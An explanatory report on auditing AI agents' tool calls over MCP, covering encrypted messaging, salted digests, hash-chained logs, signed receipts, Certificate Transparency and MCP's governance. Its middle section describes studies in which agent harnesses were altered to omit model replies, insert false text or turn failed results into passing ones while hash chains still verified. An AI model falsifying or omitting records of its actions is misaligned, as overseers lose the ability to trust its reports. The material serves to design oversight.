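Stanger (2026), of the NSA, reported in March that the group still resisted accommodating monitoring by companies, and advised those companies to ask first whether they needed to monitor. A US executive order requires federal systems to support TLS 1.3 by January 2030, so agencies that depend on the old method will have to replace it.

None of NIST's methods lets an outsider read the traffic without the company's help. Its guide covers only application servers in data centres that the company controls. The rejected option wouldn't have helped against a dishonest shop either, because both client and server had to opt in. In the TLS dispute, the people who wanted to read the traffic already owned at least one end of the connection, while a consumer regulator owns neither.

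### Messages that a gateway can't open

TLS protects each connection separately. When an agent's call to a refund server passes through a gateway, the gateway decrypts the call, can read it, and encrypts it again for the next connection. End-to-end encryption protects the message itself, so any machine in between can forward it but can't read it.

Some agent protocols include end-to-end encryption in their design. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places SLIM, a secure messaging system from the AGNTCY project, alongside MCP and A2A, as the layer that carries agents' messages. SLIM's relays need a message's destination but not its contents. SLIM uses Messaging Layer Security, an IETF standard for encrypted group chats. The Agent Network Protocol, a community project for agents that don't belong to the same company, gives each agent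 a cryptographic identity and includes a design for end-to-end encryption between those identities.

If the shop's agent sent its refund request through such a system, the relay's operator would see which parties were exchanging messages, how often, and how much data they sent. The operator couldn't apply the 300-dollar limit, because it couldn't read the refund amount or tell that the message was a refund request. The shop would have to move that check into its own agent software or the tool server. Encryption helps protect customers' privacy when an unfamiliar company runs the relay, but it also prevents that company from acting as an independent check.

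A group chat also allows more open monitoring. An auditor could join as a member and receive every message, and the encryption software would list the auditor among the participants. This comes close to the suggestion in London that the client should know every listener. However, a member could still secretly copy messages to someone else, and the shop could start another group without the auditor.

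An auditor who can read the messages between agents may still learn little from them. Under A2A, an agent can delegate a task without seeing the other agent's plans, tools or instructions. Xiong and colleagues think this makes it easier for companies to work together but harder to verify what happened or assign liability. If the shop's agent asks a courier's agent to "resolve the return", the request doesn't show an auditor how the courier's agent will do it.

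### Sharing less than the whole call

An overseer often needs only part of a call. For example, a regulator looking for shops that reject too many claims needs the number of claims, their outcomes and perhaps their amounts, but not the customers' names or what they wrote.

The simplest way is for an endpoint to report those facts. Stripe could send a regulator each shop's monthly refund totals without changing MCP or weakening TLS. Companies in many industries already produce reports like this from their records. The regulator has to trust the company that writes the report, which is easier if that company is the payment service rather than the shop.

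An endpoint could also send the network a signal outside the encryption. QUIC, which carries much of today's web traffic, has an optional "spin bit" that flips about once per round trip, so that a network operator can measure delays without reading the encrypted content. An equivalent for agents might be a visible mark meaning "an agent sent this". It would help a network operator count agents, but someone running an agent dishonestly could leave it out. Anyone else on the route could also see the mark, including a government that wanted to block agents. A signature that only the website can read, as in Web Bot Auth, avoids that exposure.

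Another approach, ETSI's Middlebox Security Protocol, lets the endpoints choose which parts of a connection a gateway can read. They could let it see the tool's name and the amount but not the customer's message. ETSI lists audit duties in regulated industries among the protocol's uses and offers a reference implementation. The IETF (2017) raised concerns about an earlier version, chiefly that it too used the name TLS. Both ends have to support the protocol, so a shop couldn't use it with an ordinary MCP server.

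Selective disclosure makes it possible to reveal one field of a record later and prove that nobody has changed it. The refund server could compute a digest for each field, mixed with a random number called a salt:

```
d1 = digest(salt1, "order",      "A-1042")
d2 = digest(salt2, "amount_usd", 400)
d3 = digest(salt3, "reason",     "arrived broken")
```

The server signs the three digests and sends them to the auditor immediately. The auditor can't recover a field from its digest, and the salts prevent it from finding the amount by hashing every amount from 1 to 10,000. If a customer later complains about the amount, the server reveals 400 and salt2. The auditor recomputes d2 and compares it with the signed copy, without seeing the order number or the reason. This proves that the server recorded that amount at the time, but not that the record was true or that the server sent a record for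 every refund.

Mobile driving licences use salted digests so that a shop can check a customer's age without seeing their address. The IETF has standardised a version for signed web credentials. MCP and its headers include nothing similar, although a tool server could add salted digests to its own records.

If a check needs the whole call, it could run inside secure hardware, a part of a processor that keeps its memory secret even from the machine's owner. It would work like this for the refund:

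1. The regulator and the shop agree on a checking program and publish its code.
2. The hardware signs a statement that it is running exactly that program.
3. The client verifies the statement, then sends the program an encrypted copy of each refund call.
4. The program decrypts the calls, looks for the pattern they agreed on and reports only a result, such as "more than 5 percent of refunds went to the same account".

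Signal uses hardware of this kind to find which of a user's contacts have accounts, and Apple uses a related design to run AI requests in its data centres without keeping users' data. Both systems protect users from the company that runs the service. An oversight program would have to protect customers from the regulator and also protect the result from the shop, which might own the machine. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from secure hardware, most easily when they could physically handle it, so it would be safer for a third party to hold the machine.

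The shop could still send the program only some of its calls. A payment service could close that gap by running the program on every refund it receives.

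## Whether an outsider can trust the records

An auditor usually starts work long after the calls were made and, like that checking program, sees only what somebody else provides. Suppose the shop learns a month later that the coffee machine never broke. The auditor wants to know who authorised the refund, which agent issued it, what instructions the agent had, which tools it called and what happened next.

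MCP itself stores nothing. It determines what the messages contain, and the companies at each end decide whether to keep them.

| The auditor's question | What the MCP messages contain | What depends on the companies involved | What may be in nobody's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the refund? | A token that leads to an account | The record of the sign-in and of any approval | What the person who approved it understood |
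| Which agent acted? | A name and version that nobody verifies | The shop's own labels for its agents | The answer, if several agents share one key |
| What instructions did it have? | Nothing, beyond the tool's description | The host's copy of the instructions and conversation | Why the model followed one instruction over another |
| What did it call? | The tool and its arguments | Logs at the host, gateway and server | Actions by a route that nobody logs |
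| What happened next? | The server's reply | The payment service's record of the money | Whether the machine was broken |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. An access token can fix this by naming both the person and the agent, and a common token format already has a field for the agent's name. But the issuer has to include both names in the token, and the service has to log them.

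Records of approval can also mislead. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. Before the agent sent one email to a press address, its chat window logged that a user had clicked to confirm. But the firm's policy required a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment through a separate authorization server, and that server had no record of such an approval. If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the firm's claim, although the user may well have wanted to send it. An approval for the refund should likewise name the order and the 400 dollars, because otherwise the shop could present a click that approved only 40 dollars.

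Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, rated MCP "Partial" on audit because it gives tool calls a regular structure but has no tamper-evident log. They rated it "Absent" on human escalation because it has no rules for sending a decision to a person when, for example, the agents' confidence is low. The other four protocols they examined also lacked such rules. They assessed the November 2025 version of MCP, and part of its credit for audit came from sessions, which the July revision removed.

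Duraphe writes in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published by the privacy association IAPP in September 2026, that the July revision of MCP gave companies real control over which agents can reach which systems but left the protocol without built-in standards for tracing and logging. This slightly understates the support for tracing, since the revision standardised optional trace fields, but it is right about logging.

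### Unaltered, complete and true

An auditor wants a complete, unaltered log with accurate entries. Software can do a lot to ensure that nobody has altered the log, but much less to ensure that it is complete and accurate.

The usual protection against alteration is a hash chain. The logging program computes a digest of each entry together with the digest before it:

```
h1 = digest("looked up order A-1042")
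h2 = digest(h1, "refunded 400 dollars")
h3 = digest(h2, "told the customer")
```

If someone later changes 400 to 40, h2 and h3 no longer match. But the shop could change the entry and recompute the digests. The chain therefore protects against the shop only if an outsider already holds a later digest, such as h3. A signature has the same weakness when the shop holds the signing key, because the shop can sign the new version too.

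Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested ways to detect tampering on simulated logs of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted entries at ten positions. A hash chain detected nine of the ten changes but missed the one to the last entry, which has no later entry to expose it. Storing a combined digest for each batch of entries caught that change too. Neither method could detect a fork, in which the operator keeps two consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people. To catch forks, the paper's system publishes a digest of each batch on a public blockchain, so everyone can check their copy against the same value.

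Recording an event took only about 0.05 milliseconds, and publishing digests for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30. An intruder could still rewrite anything recorded since the last published digest. At one event per second and 100 events per batch, that is up to 100 seconds of activity. Bindschaedler and his colleagues say they don't try to guarantee that the log is complete. If an action never reaches the recorder, the log will still pass every check.

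Dai, Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with coding agents in *Hearsay* (2026). They modified the program that runs one agent so that it wrote false records as it worked. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had not written. Its hash chain verified all 28 records.

Omissions can also be accidental. The agent software SWE-agent rejects a reply that contains several tool calls at once, then saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, this or a similar fault left 19 records that looked complete but were missing tool calls the model had made. Dai and colleagues also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

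An outsider who reads a log carefully can still miss alterations. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, the best AI reader noticed 49 percent of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5 percent of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, noticed 37 percent and wrongly suspected 10 percent.

### Comparing two records

It is much easier to find an omission with a second record that the shop didn't write. If an independent company runs the refund server, the auditor can compare its log with the agent's:

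| Order | Agent's log | Refund server's log | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1042 | 400-dollar refund | 400-dollar refund | The records agree |
| A-1043 | Nothing | 250-dollar refund | The agent's log omits a refund, or a person used the same account |
| A-1044 | 90-dollar refund | Nothing | The request never arrived, or one of the logs is wrong |

Dai and colleagues tested this method by keeping a separate ledger of everything that passed between the agent software and the model, and of every program the agent started. They fixed the rules for comparing the ledger with the records before the main test. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. This is strong evidence that the method works for coding agents in a sandbox, where the ledger can cover every route out of the sandbox. A shop's agent with a browser has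 more ways to bypass the ledger.

The test also assumed that whoever keeps the ledger is honest. To check this, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that all of them matched the ledger exactly. An auditor could ask a provider for the same copies if the shop uses an outside model and the provider still has them.

Two records can agree and both be false. In another test, the agent software changed a failed result into a passing one before the model saw it, so the false result appeared in both the record and the model's traffic. A separate log of how each program ended exposed the change in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. In the refund example, a server could reply "refunded" without contacting the payment service. The agent's log and the server's log would match, and only the payment service's records would show that no money had moved.

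The second record has to come from an independent source. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, deleted every tool call from 48 records. A check for missing required tools detected only 24 of the deletions, because the tasks in the other 24 records didn't require any particular tool. Comparing each record with a second one, made as each tool finished, detected all 48. But the same program produced both records, so the result shows that the method finds accidental losses, not that it would stop a dishonest operator.

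Zhao shows why it is easier to disprove a claim about an agent than to confirm it. Suppose the shop claims that a person approved every refund. A single refund with no approval disproves this if the log of approvals is complete. To confirm it, the auditor needs evidence that the agent's log includes every refund, and the log itself can't provide that, even if the shop has signed it. The payment service's records can provide it for refunds through that service, but not for store credit or bank transfers. When a record needed to settle the question is missing, Zhao wants auditors to return a third verdict, "undecidable", and name that record.

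That verdict is honest, but it could reward a shop for losing its logs. A regulator could remove that incentive by penalising the loss itself. Zhao advises auditors to report a lost log as a separate finding.

### Signed receipts

At the time of the call, a tool server can also sign a short receipt that others can check later as evidence. Proposals for such receipts differ mainly in who signs them.

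*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call. The model never has the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call it invented. This helps an operator whose model makes things up, but the operator controls the software and can sign false receipts. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) prints its receipt as a QR code, which survived screenshots and cropping in 97 percent of tests. Both systems use the same key to sign and check receipts, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. An outside auditor would have to trust the gateway about whether a receipt is genuine.

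Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, gives the job to the service that receives the call. For the refund, it would work like this:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The refund server checks the token and carries out the call.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the outcome, and digests of the arguments and the reply.
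4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it.
5. It adds the receipt to a public log, where the owner can find it later.

Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop and checking one took about 0.28, using a mock log. The shop couldn't forge or delete the refund server's receipts, but it could avoid creating them by acting through a service that issues none. Figuera reports that no service has adopted the scheme yet. A log operator might also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check.

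Figuera's design protects an agent's owner against the company that runs the agent. In the refund example the shop is the owner, so the only party who can decrypt the receipts may be the one under investigation. Giving the customer a second copy would help more, because the customer would then have proof, signed by an independent company, that the refund server accepted a 400-dollar refund, whatever the shop's log contains.

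AI providers don't yet give outsiders much they can use to verify records. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compared four vendors, found that Anthropic signs its models' reasoning so that its own service can recognise the text when a client sends it back. AWS logs activity on its Bedrock service but doesn't sign each call. Neither practice gives an outsider a receipt to check.

Better records also create a privacy problem. A full log can contain the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and details of access tokens, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes as a high-value target. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that even receipts can retain sensitive text or identifiers that link a person's activities. Figuera encrypts the contents, but anyone reading the public log can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the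 same token.

### Certificate Transparency

The best precedent for letting outsiders check records is Certificate Transparency, which began after a failure in 2011. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has signed a certificate for it. Any of these companies could issue a certificate for any site, and the site's owner might never find out.

In July 2011 an intruder at the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar created more than 500 false certificates, including one that worked for all of Google's sites. Somebody used it to intercept connections to Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The fraud came to light in late August, when an Iranian user's Chrome browser displayed a warning. Chrome detected the false certificate because Google had built the correct keys for its own sites into the browser, a protection that most websites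 didn't have.

The security firm Fox-IT found that DigiNotar had kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and that someone had tampered with them, so the absence of a suspicious entry proved nothing. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt in September.

Google engineers then designed public logs of certificates, and the IETF published the design in 2013. An authority submits each new certificate to several logs, whose operators promise to add it, usually within a day. Anyone can read the logs, and nobody can remove an entry without detection.

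To prove that it contains an entry, a log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest, the root, covers every entry. The log then signs the root. Suppose a browser maker wants to check that certificate 3 is in a log of eight. The browser maker computes that certificate's digest, and the log supplies the three others needed to recompute the root: h4, h12 (which covers certificates 1 and 2) and h58 (which covers 5 to 8).

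```
h3   = digest(certificate 3)
h34  = digest(h3, h4)
h14  = digest(h12, h34)
root = digest(h14, h58)
```

If the result equals the signed root, certificate 3 is in the log. Doubling the log adds one digest to the proof, so a log of a million certificates needs a proof of about 20 digests. A similar proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Observers also compare the roots they receive, in case the log's operator shows different versions to different people.

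Public certificate logs would be of limited use if authorities could leave out embarrassing certificates, so browsers refuse certificates that lack a log operator's signed promise to record them. Chrome began requiring these promises for all new certificates in 2018, Apple followed later that year, and Firefox in 2025. An authority can still issue a certificate secretly, but most people's browsers won't accept it.

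Outsiders soon caught mistakes. In September 2015 Google found in the logs that Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more within minutes, and Symantec searched again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. In 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer found further improper certificates in the logs, and over the following year browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

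Public logs are useful for oversight only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that Cloudflare uses for its domain name service. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them until September 2025. Cloudflare, which runs a monitoring service for such logs, admitted that it should have noticed earlier.

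### Why tool calls are harder

Websites already show their certificates to every visitor, so publishing them revealed fairly little, but a refund call contains a customer's order and perhaps their complaint. A log could publish only digests, but then outsiders could only confirm a record that someone had already shown them, and couldn't search the log for suspicious refunds.

Public logging is also harder to enforce for refunds than for certificates. A few browsers decide which certificates work for most of the world, while a refund needs only a payment service willing to accept it. A large payment service could require a receipt from a public log, but it has little reason to turn away business by doing so.

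An outsider would also find an improper refund harder to recognise than an improper certificate. Google knew at once that it hadn't requested the one issued for google.com. A public log would miss the refunds that a dishonest shop stalls, so a regulator would have to find those by comparing customers' complaints with the payment service's records.

The public parts of MCP are much better suited to this method. Registries could log every version of a server's code and tool descriptions, and hosts could refuse versions that aren't in the log. The Go programming language has done something similar for its software packages since 2019. With the unofficial Postmark server, such a log would have made it impossible to send the version that began stealing emails only to selected victims. Every researcher would have had the same copy of that version, though someone would still have had to read the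 code to find the theft.

### Who has a right to the records

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and machinery. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review.

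Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the company that provides a high-risk system to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. The Act places a similar duty on companies that use such systems. A national authority can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons, but the Act gives researchers and affected companies no general right to see them.

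An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop would have none of these duties. That would change if the agent also decided which customers could pay in instalments, because it would then be assessing credit. Either way, a customer in the EU can request the personal data the shop holds about them. This may include the refund record, but not other customers' records or the pattern across them.

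Zhao points out that even where the Act applies, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A system could meet the logging duty with a log that its own software writes and nobody else can check. European and international logging standards were still unfinished in September 2026. They could require a second, independent record of important actions, as Zhao proposes.

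There is also little guidance for systems with several agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever coordinates the agents responsible for keeping their records consistent. It also recommends that developers log plans that an agent considered and rejected, which could help explain a bad refund. But if the shop coordinates its own agent and the courier's, the main record of both again belongs to the shop.

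In the United States, six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Reuters reported the deadline on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitments are voluntary and cover companies that develop AI or supply its chips, not the shops that use it. Auditors may also hesitate to criticise a company that chooses and pays them, a familiar concern with the assessors who check card security at shops.

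The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Liability would give developers a reason to keep records that could clear them. If the draft passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

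None of this would give an auditor the shop's refund log. A consumer regulator may be able to demand it under general law, but only if the shop kept it. The regulator would do better to request the payment service's records before telling the shop which refunds it is investigating.

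## Who decides what the protocol requires

A regulator would depend less on each company's records if MCP required a trustworthy record. Suppose a consumer regulator proposed that whenever a tool call changes something, the server must return a signed receipt and the client must keep it for six months. Eight people would vote on the proposal, and two of them could veto it.

### The maintainers

Under the governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), its two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, have the final say on everything in the project. They also appoint and remove the six core maintainers, who steer the specification with them. Bucknall and colleagues report that lead maintainers are appointed for life. Open-source developers call this arrangement a "benevolent dictator for life". PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models, has it too, but a large majority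 of PyTorch's core maintainers can remove the lead, while MCP gives its core maintainers no procedure for doing so.

Maintainers hold their seats as individuals, so they keep them when they change jobs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal that set this up called for decisions to put the protocol's integrity ahead of corporate interests. But in October 2026, all eight maintainers worked for companies at the top tier of the AAIF, the foundation that houses MCP.

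Changing the governance rules is harder still for an outsider. Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment, and two-thirds of the core maintainers must then approve it, as must a Linux Foundation company. Soria Parra wrote the proposal for the amendment and succession rules, *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (2025), and was also its sponsor, the person who guides a proposal through review.

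### The foundation

The AAIF has a governing board, which controls the budget and admits new projects, and a technical committee, which oversees good practice across the projects. Eight "platinum" members each have a seat on both: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter allows no more than eight platinum members, and these eight have been the members since the launch. The foundation's price list puts platinum membership at 350,000 dollars and marks it "Not Available".

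Gold members pay 200,000 dollars and together elect one board member. Silver members have no seat on either body. A regulator could join free as an associate and propose a working group, but it would have no vote. The foundation had 305 members by October, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), and 297 of them had no board seat except the one the gold members elect.

For the foundation's first three years, the platinum members that contributed a founding project (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI) can also veto charter amendments, new policies, a higher platinum cap and additional projects. Bucknall and colleagues found neither the cap nor the veto at two similar Linux Foundation funds, the PyTorch Foundation and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation also has a separate board for companies that use its software without selling it. The AAIF has no such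 board, and its leadership overlaps with MCP's, with an MCP lead maintainer as chair of the technical committee and a core maintainer as co-chair.

In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026), who works at AWS and chairs the foundation's governing board, presents the gold members' seat as a sign of "inclusive, community-driven governance". Anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings, and members at every level can join the working groups, including one on observability and traceability and another on regulatory alignment. A regulator could sensibly start with those two groups, though they can only make proposals to the board and the committee.

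Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, credit the AAIF with moving protocol governance into a "neutral institutional setting" early on. This is more neutral than leaving MCP with Anthropic alone, but all eight companies that run the AAIF have a commercial interest in agents, and a regulator's proposal would probably impose duties on some of them.

### How the IETF chooses its leaders

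The IETF has no members, so anyone can join one of its working groups. Groups decide by rough consensus, which the chair may judge by asking people in the room to hum for or against. The chair also has to make sure the group addresses objections.

A nominating committee of ten people, drawn at random from experienced participants, chooses most of the IETF's leaders. A person can qualify for the draw by attending three of the last five meetings. Most leaders serve two-year terms. If 20 qualified participants sign a petition to remove a leader, a second randomly drawn committee votes on it, and removal requires a three-quarters majority.

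The IETF is less open in practice than its rules suggest. Large companies pay staff to take part full-time "as individuals". In the 2010s, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 percent of the drafts. Critics also describe a confrontational culture that shuts out non-profit organisations. Bucknall and colleagues don't recommend copying the IETF, and they acknowledge that a few thousand unrepresentative engineers make decisions for billions of people.

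Open governance also doesn't guarantee that a standard will support oversight. The IETF refused both the wiretapping feature and the banks' request for a way to decrypt TLS 1.3. A regulator that proposed its receipt rule to a body like the IETF might be refused too. But if its staff attended enough meetings, it could help choose the next leaders, whereas at MCP it could only try to persuade the current ones.

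### Whether a small group is faster

Defenders of MCP's structure usually argue that a young protocol needs a few people who can keep its design coherent and decide quickly. Bucknall and colleagues accept that this could even help security, because leaders could impose a safeguard that a larger group would argue about for years. They object that the three-year veto is the only temporary part of the arrangement.

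There is some evidence that the protocol can change quickly. MCP Apps, which lets a tool show forms and dashboards inside a chat, began as a proposal in November 2025. By late January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had turned it into an official extension, and ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code supported it. The proposal for interceptors also dates from November 2025, but WorkOS still described it as a draft in July 2026.

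The comparison between MCP Apps and interceptors is imperfect, since MCP Apps built on two existing projects and interceptors raise harder design questions. But it fits a simple explanation: a small group moves fastest on features its own products need, and those products don't need a receipt for regulators.

### The path of a mandatory receipt

The Model Context Protocol guidelines describe how a proposal becomes part of the specification. For the regulator's receipt, the main steps would be:

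| Step | Who decides | How the proposal could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sponsor | A working group, or rarely the core maintainers | The group declines, and the proposal goes dormant after 180 days |
| Build a prototype | The proposer | The regulator has nobody to write the code |
| Win the vote | The eight core and lead maintainers | Fewer than five vote in favour, or a lead maintainer uses the veto |
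| Add a conformance test | The sponsor and the people who maintain the tests | Nobody writes a test that passes review |
| Reach developers | The maintainers of each software kit | They add it late or not at all |

The first step may be the hardest. A working group's leads can close a proposal that doesn't fit the roadmap, but they must give reasons, and the proposer can appeal to the core maintainers. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer and, according to the November Model Context Protocol roadmap, face "a higher bar for justification".

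Audit records came close to being a priority in 2026. In March, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed audit trails first among the problems that companies had with MCP. It expected most solutions to be optional extensions, because business needs "shouldn't make the base protocol heavier for everyone else". Five months later, a second Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap post reported that most of this work had arrived as improvements to authorization. None of the five priority areas in the November roadmap includes an audit record, and none of the 46 proposals in the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final work mentions one in its title.

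Those audit trails were for companies that want to monitor their own agents. A record meant for outsiders would have fewer supporters in working groups.

The vote is open for seven days. More than half of all eight maintainers have to vote in favour, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The maintainers publish the tally and their reasons, from which the regulator could learn why its proposal failed. The review window for the March 2027 release closes in mid-January, so a proposal that started in December 2026 would realistically have to aim for the September 2027 release.

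### What a conformance test can check

Since 2026, a new requirement in the Model Context Protocol can't become final without a test that developers can run. The proposal behind this policy limits the tests to behaviour that another program could detect, mostly in the messages. A test could therefore check that a server returned a receipt, but not that the shop's client kept it for six months, because that happens inside the shop's own systems.

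The wording of the rule affects what can be tested. If the regulator asked only that hosts keep a log, the proposal would be exempt from testing. If it asked the client to include the previous receipt's digest in its next request, a test could detect a client that discarded the receipt immediately, but not one that discarded it a week later. The regulator should also insist on MUST, because failing a SHOULD only produces a warning.

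The project uses these tests to rank its official software kits. A kit must pass every test to reach the top tier and 80 percent to reach the second, so a kit that doesn't support receipts could still reach the second. Companies that write their own clients don't have to run the tests. A company could also keep an old client that declares an earlier version of the protocol, as long as servers accept that version.

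### Extensions and forks

The regulator could avoid the vote by publishing an extension, an optional addition that clients and servers can agree to use. Official extensions need the core maintainers' approval, but *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) also allows unofficial ones that people outside the project design and run. The regulator would only need its own web domain to name its extension.

Getting anyone to use it is difficult. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* says that extensions are "always disabled by default", and maintainers of the software kits may ignore them, so a dishonest shop would leave the receipts off.

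But the same rules let a server reject any client that lacks an extension it requires. Stripe could require the receipt extension without any maintainer's vote, and a shop's agent would then have to support it to use Stripe's MCP server. Stripe would have to apply a similar rule to its ordinary programming interface, or agents could use that instead. An extension would achieve much less where the shop runs both the client and the server.

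A fork, or rival version of the protocol, looks much less promising. The licence lets anyone copy and change the specification, but not use the MCP name in a way that suggests endorsement. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete in practice, since the companies most able to support one already back MCP through the AAIF. Supporting a fork with mandatory receipts would also mean taking on an extra duty. The shop's customers also have an interest in the receipts, but they could hardly maintain a protocol.

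### Why a written requirement may not spread

Even a requirement that survives all of this may go unused for years, as happened with encrypted web browsing (HTTPS) and DNSSEC. RPKI, which lets networks check who is entitled to announce a block of internet addresses, also spread slowly. Its standard came four years after a false announcement took down YouTube.

| Standard | Published | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
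| HTTPS | 2000 | Half of the most popular websites still defaulted to unencrypted connections in 2017 |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10 percent in 2026 |
| RPKI | 2012 | Reached about 50 percent only recently |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which standard did best, but the standards faced similar obstacles. Early adopters took on the burden, while much of the benefit depended on what others did. A domain owner who signs records under DNSSEC gains little until other people's computers check the signatures, and other people have little reason to check until most owners sign. Receipts have the same problem, because a server's signature is of little use until somebody verifies it.

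The three things that eventually moved HTTPS each have a rough equivalent for tool calls.

Free tools came first. Websites used to pay for certificates, which even knowledgeable administrators struggled to install. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, made certificates free and automated much of the work. The official MCP kits could likewise create, check and store receipts automatically. That would remove most of the technical work for an honest shop, but not the legal risk of keeping evidence that a regulator might use against it.

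Just as browsers warn their users, a chat application could warn its user before connecting to a server that doesn't issue receipts. This would do little in the refund case, because the shop chooses the host and the customer never sees the warning. The payment service is better placed to set the default in that case. The rule on extensions is also an obstacle, because official kits can't turn receipts on by default unless the maintainers first make receipts part of the core protocol.

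The third was a mandate. The US government required federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Much earlier, the payment card industry had required encryption for card payments, so HTTPS was common in online shops long before it was elsewhere. A government could require receipts from any tool server its agencies use, and suppliers that built the feature for one customer might then offer it to all. But the requirement wouldn't bind a shop that doesn't want its records checked.

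### Public bodies

The US standards agency NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to promote trusted adoption of agents and secure US dominance in the technology. So far it has supported a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization and a request for comments on their security, neither of which sets requirements for MCP. Bucknall and colleagues welcome the initiative's engagement with protocols that companies develop, because governments can no longer assume that important standards will come from official bodies.

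The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, published requirements and evaluation methods for AI agents in March 2025. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, is also developing standards for agents. The Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group are gold members of the AAIF, so they help elect someone to the shared board seat.

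A rival standard from a public body could easily fail. In the 1980s, international committees designed a set of network protocols called OSI, with support from the European Community and large manufacturers such as IBM. Governments in Europe and the United States told their agencies to use it. But the specifications were so complex that it was hard to make different companies' products work together. Meanwhile, universities already had working software for TCP/IP, the protocols behind today's internet, and by the early 1990s many OSI committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP.

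The HTTPS mandate fared better, probably because it required agencies to adopt a working technology that browsers already supported. A regulator that wants receipts should likewise test an extension with a few large services before requiring it.

The IETF controls some of the standards that MCP uses, though not MCP itself. MCP's maintainers plan to coordinate their work on agents' identities with two IETF groups, one responsible for OAuth and the other for the identities of programs running in the cloud. A regulator can join both groups on the same terms as Anthropic. Farley's draft, *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, proposes a format for something like the regulator's receipt. It is a signed record of who allowed or refused a tool call, when, and under which policy result, and is intended particularly for MCP. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF hasn't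 endorsed this one. If the IETF adopted it, an open process would settle the format, but MCP's maintainers would still decide whether to require it.

### Evidence of help or harm

Bucknall and colleagues warn that MCP's lead maintainers could favour their employers' products, block features that help competitors or refuse security measures that their employers dislike. They don't claim that anyone has abused control of MCP. They examined who takes part in decisions and who can hold the leaders to account, but did not assess whether the decisions have served people well.

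The record so far is mixed. The July revision strengthened authorization, but Anthropic refused to change how the kits start local servers, and audit records have become a lower priority. The refusal and the delay don't establish a motive, since an engineer with no ties to these companies might also want to keep the base protocol light, for the reasons behind the end-to-end argument.

Researchers could learn more from the proposals, which are public. They could ask people who don't know the outcomes to label each proposal according to whether it would mainly help operators, competitors or outsiders. They could then compare how often the maintainers accepted each kind and how long they took, allowing for the complexity of the change and the quality of the prototype. Suppose proposals that help outsiders failed far more often than equally simple ones that help operators. That would suggest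 that company control was harming oversight, particularly if the maintainers' stated reasons didn't apply equally to both.

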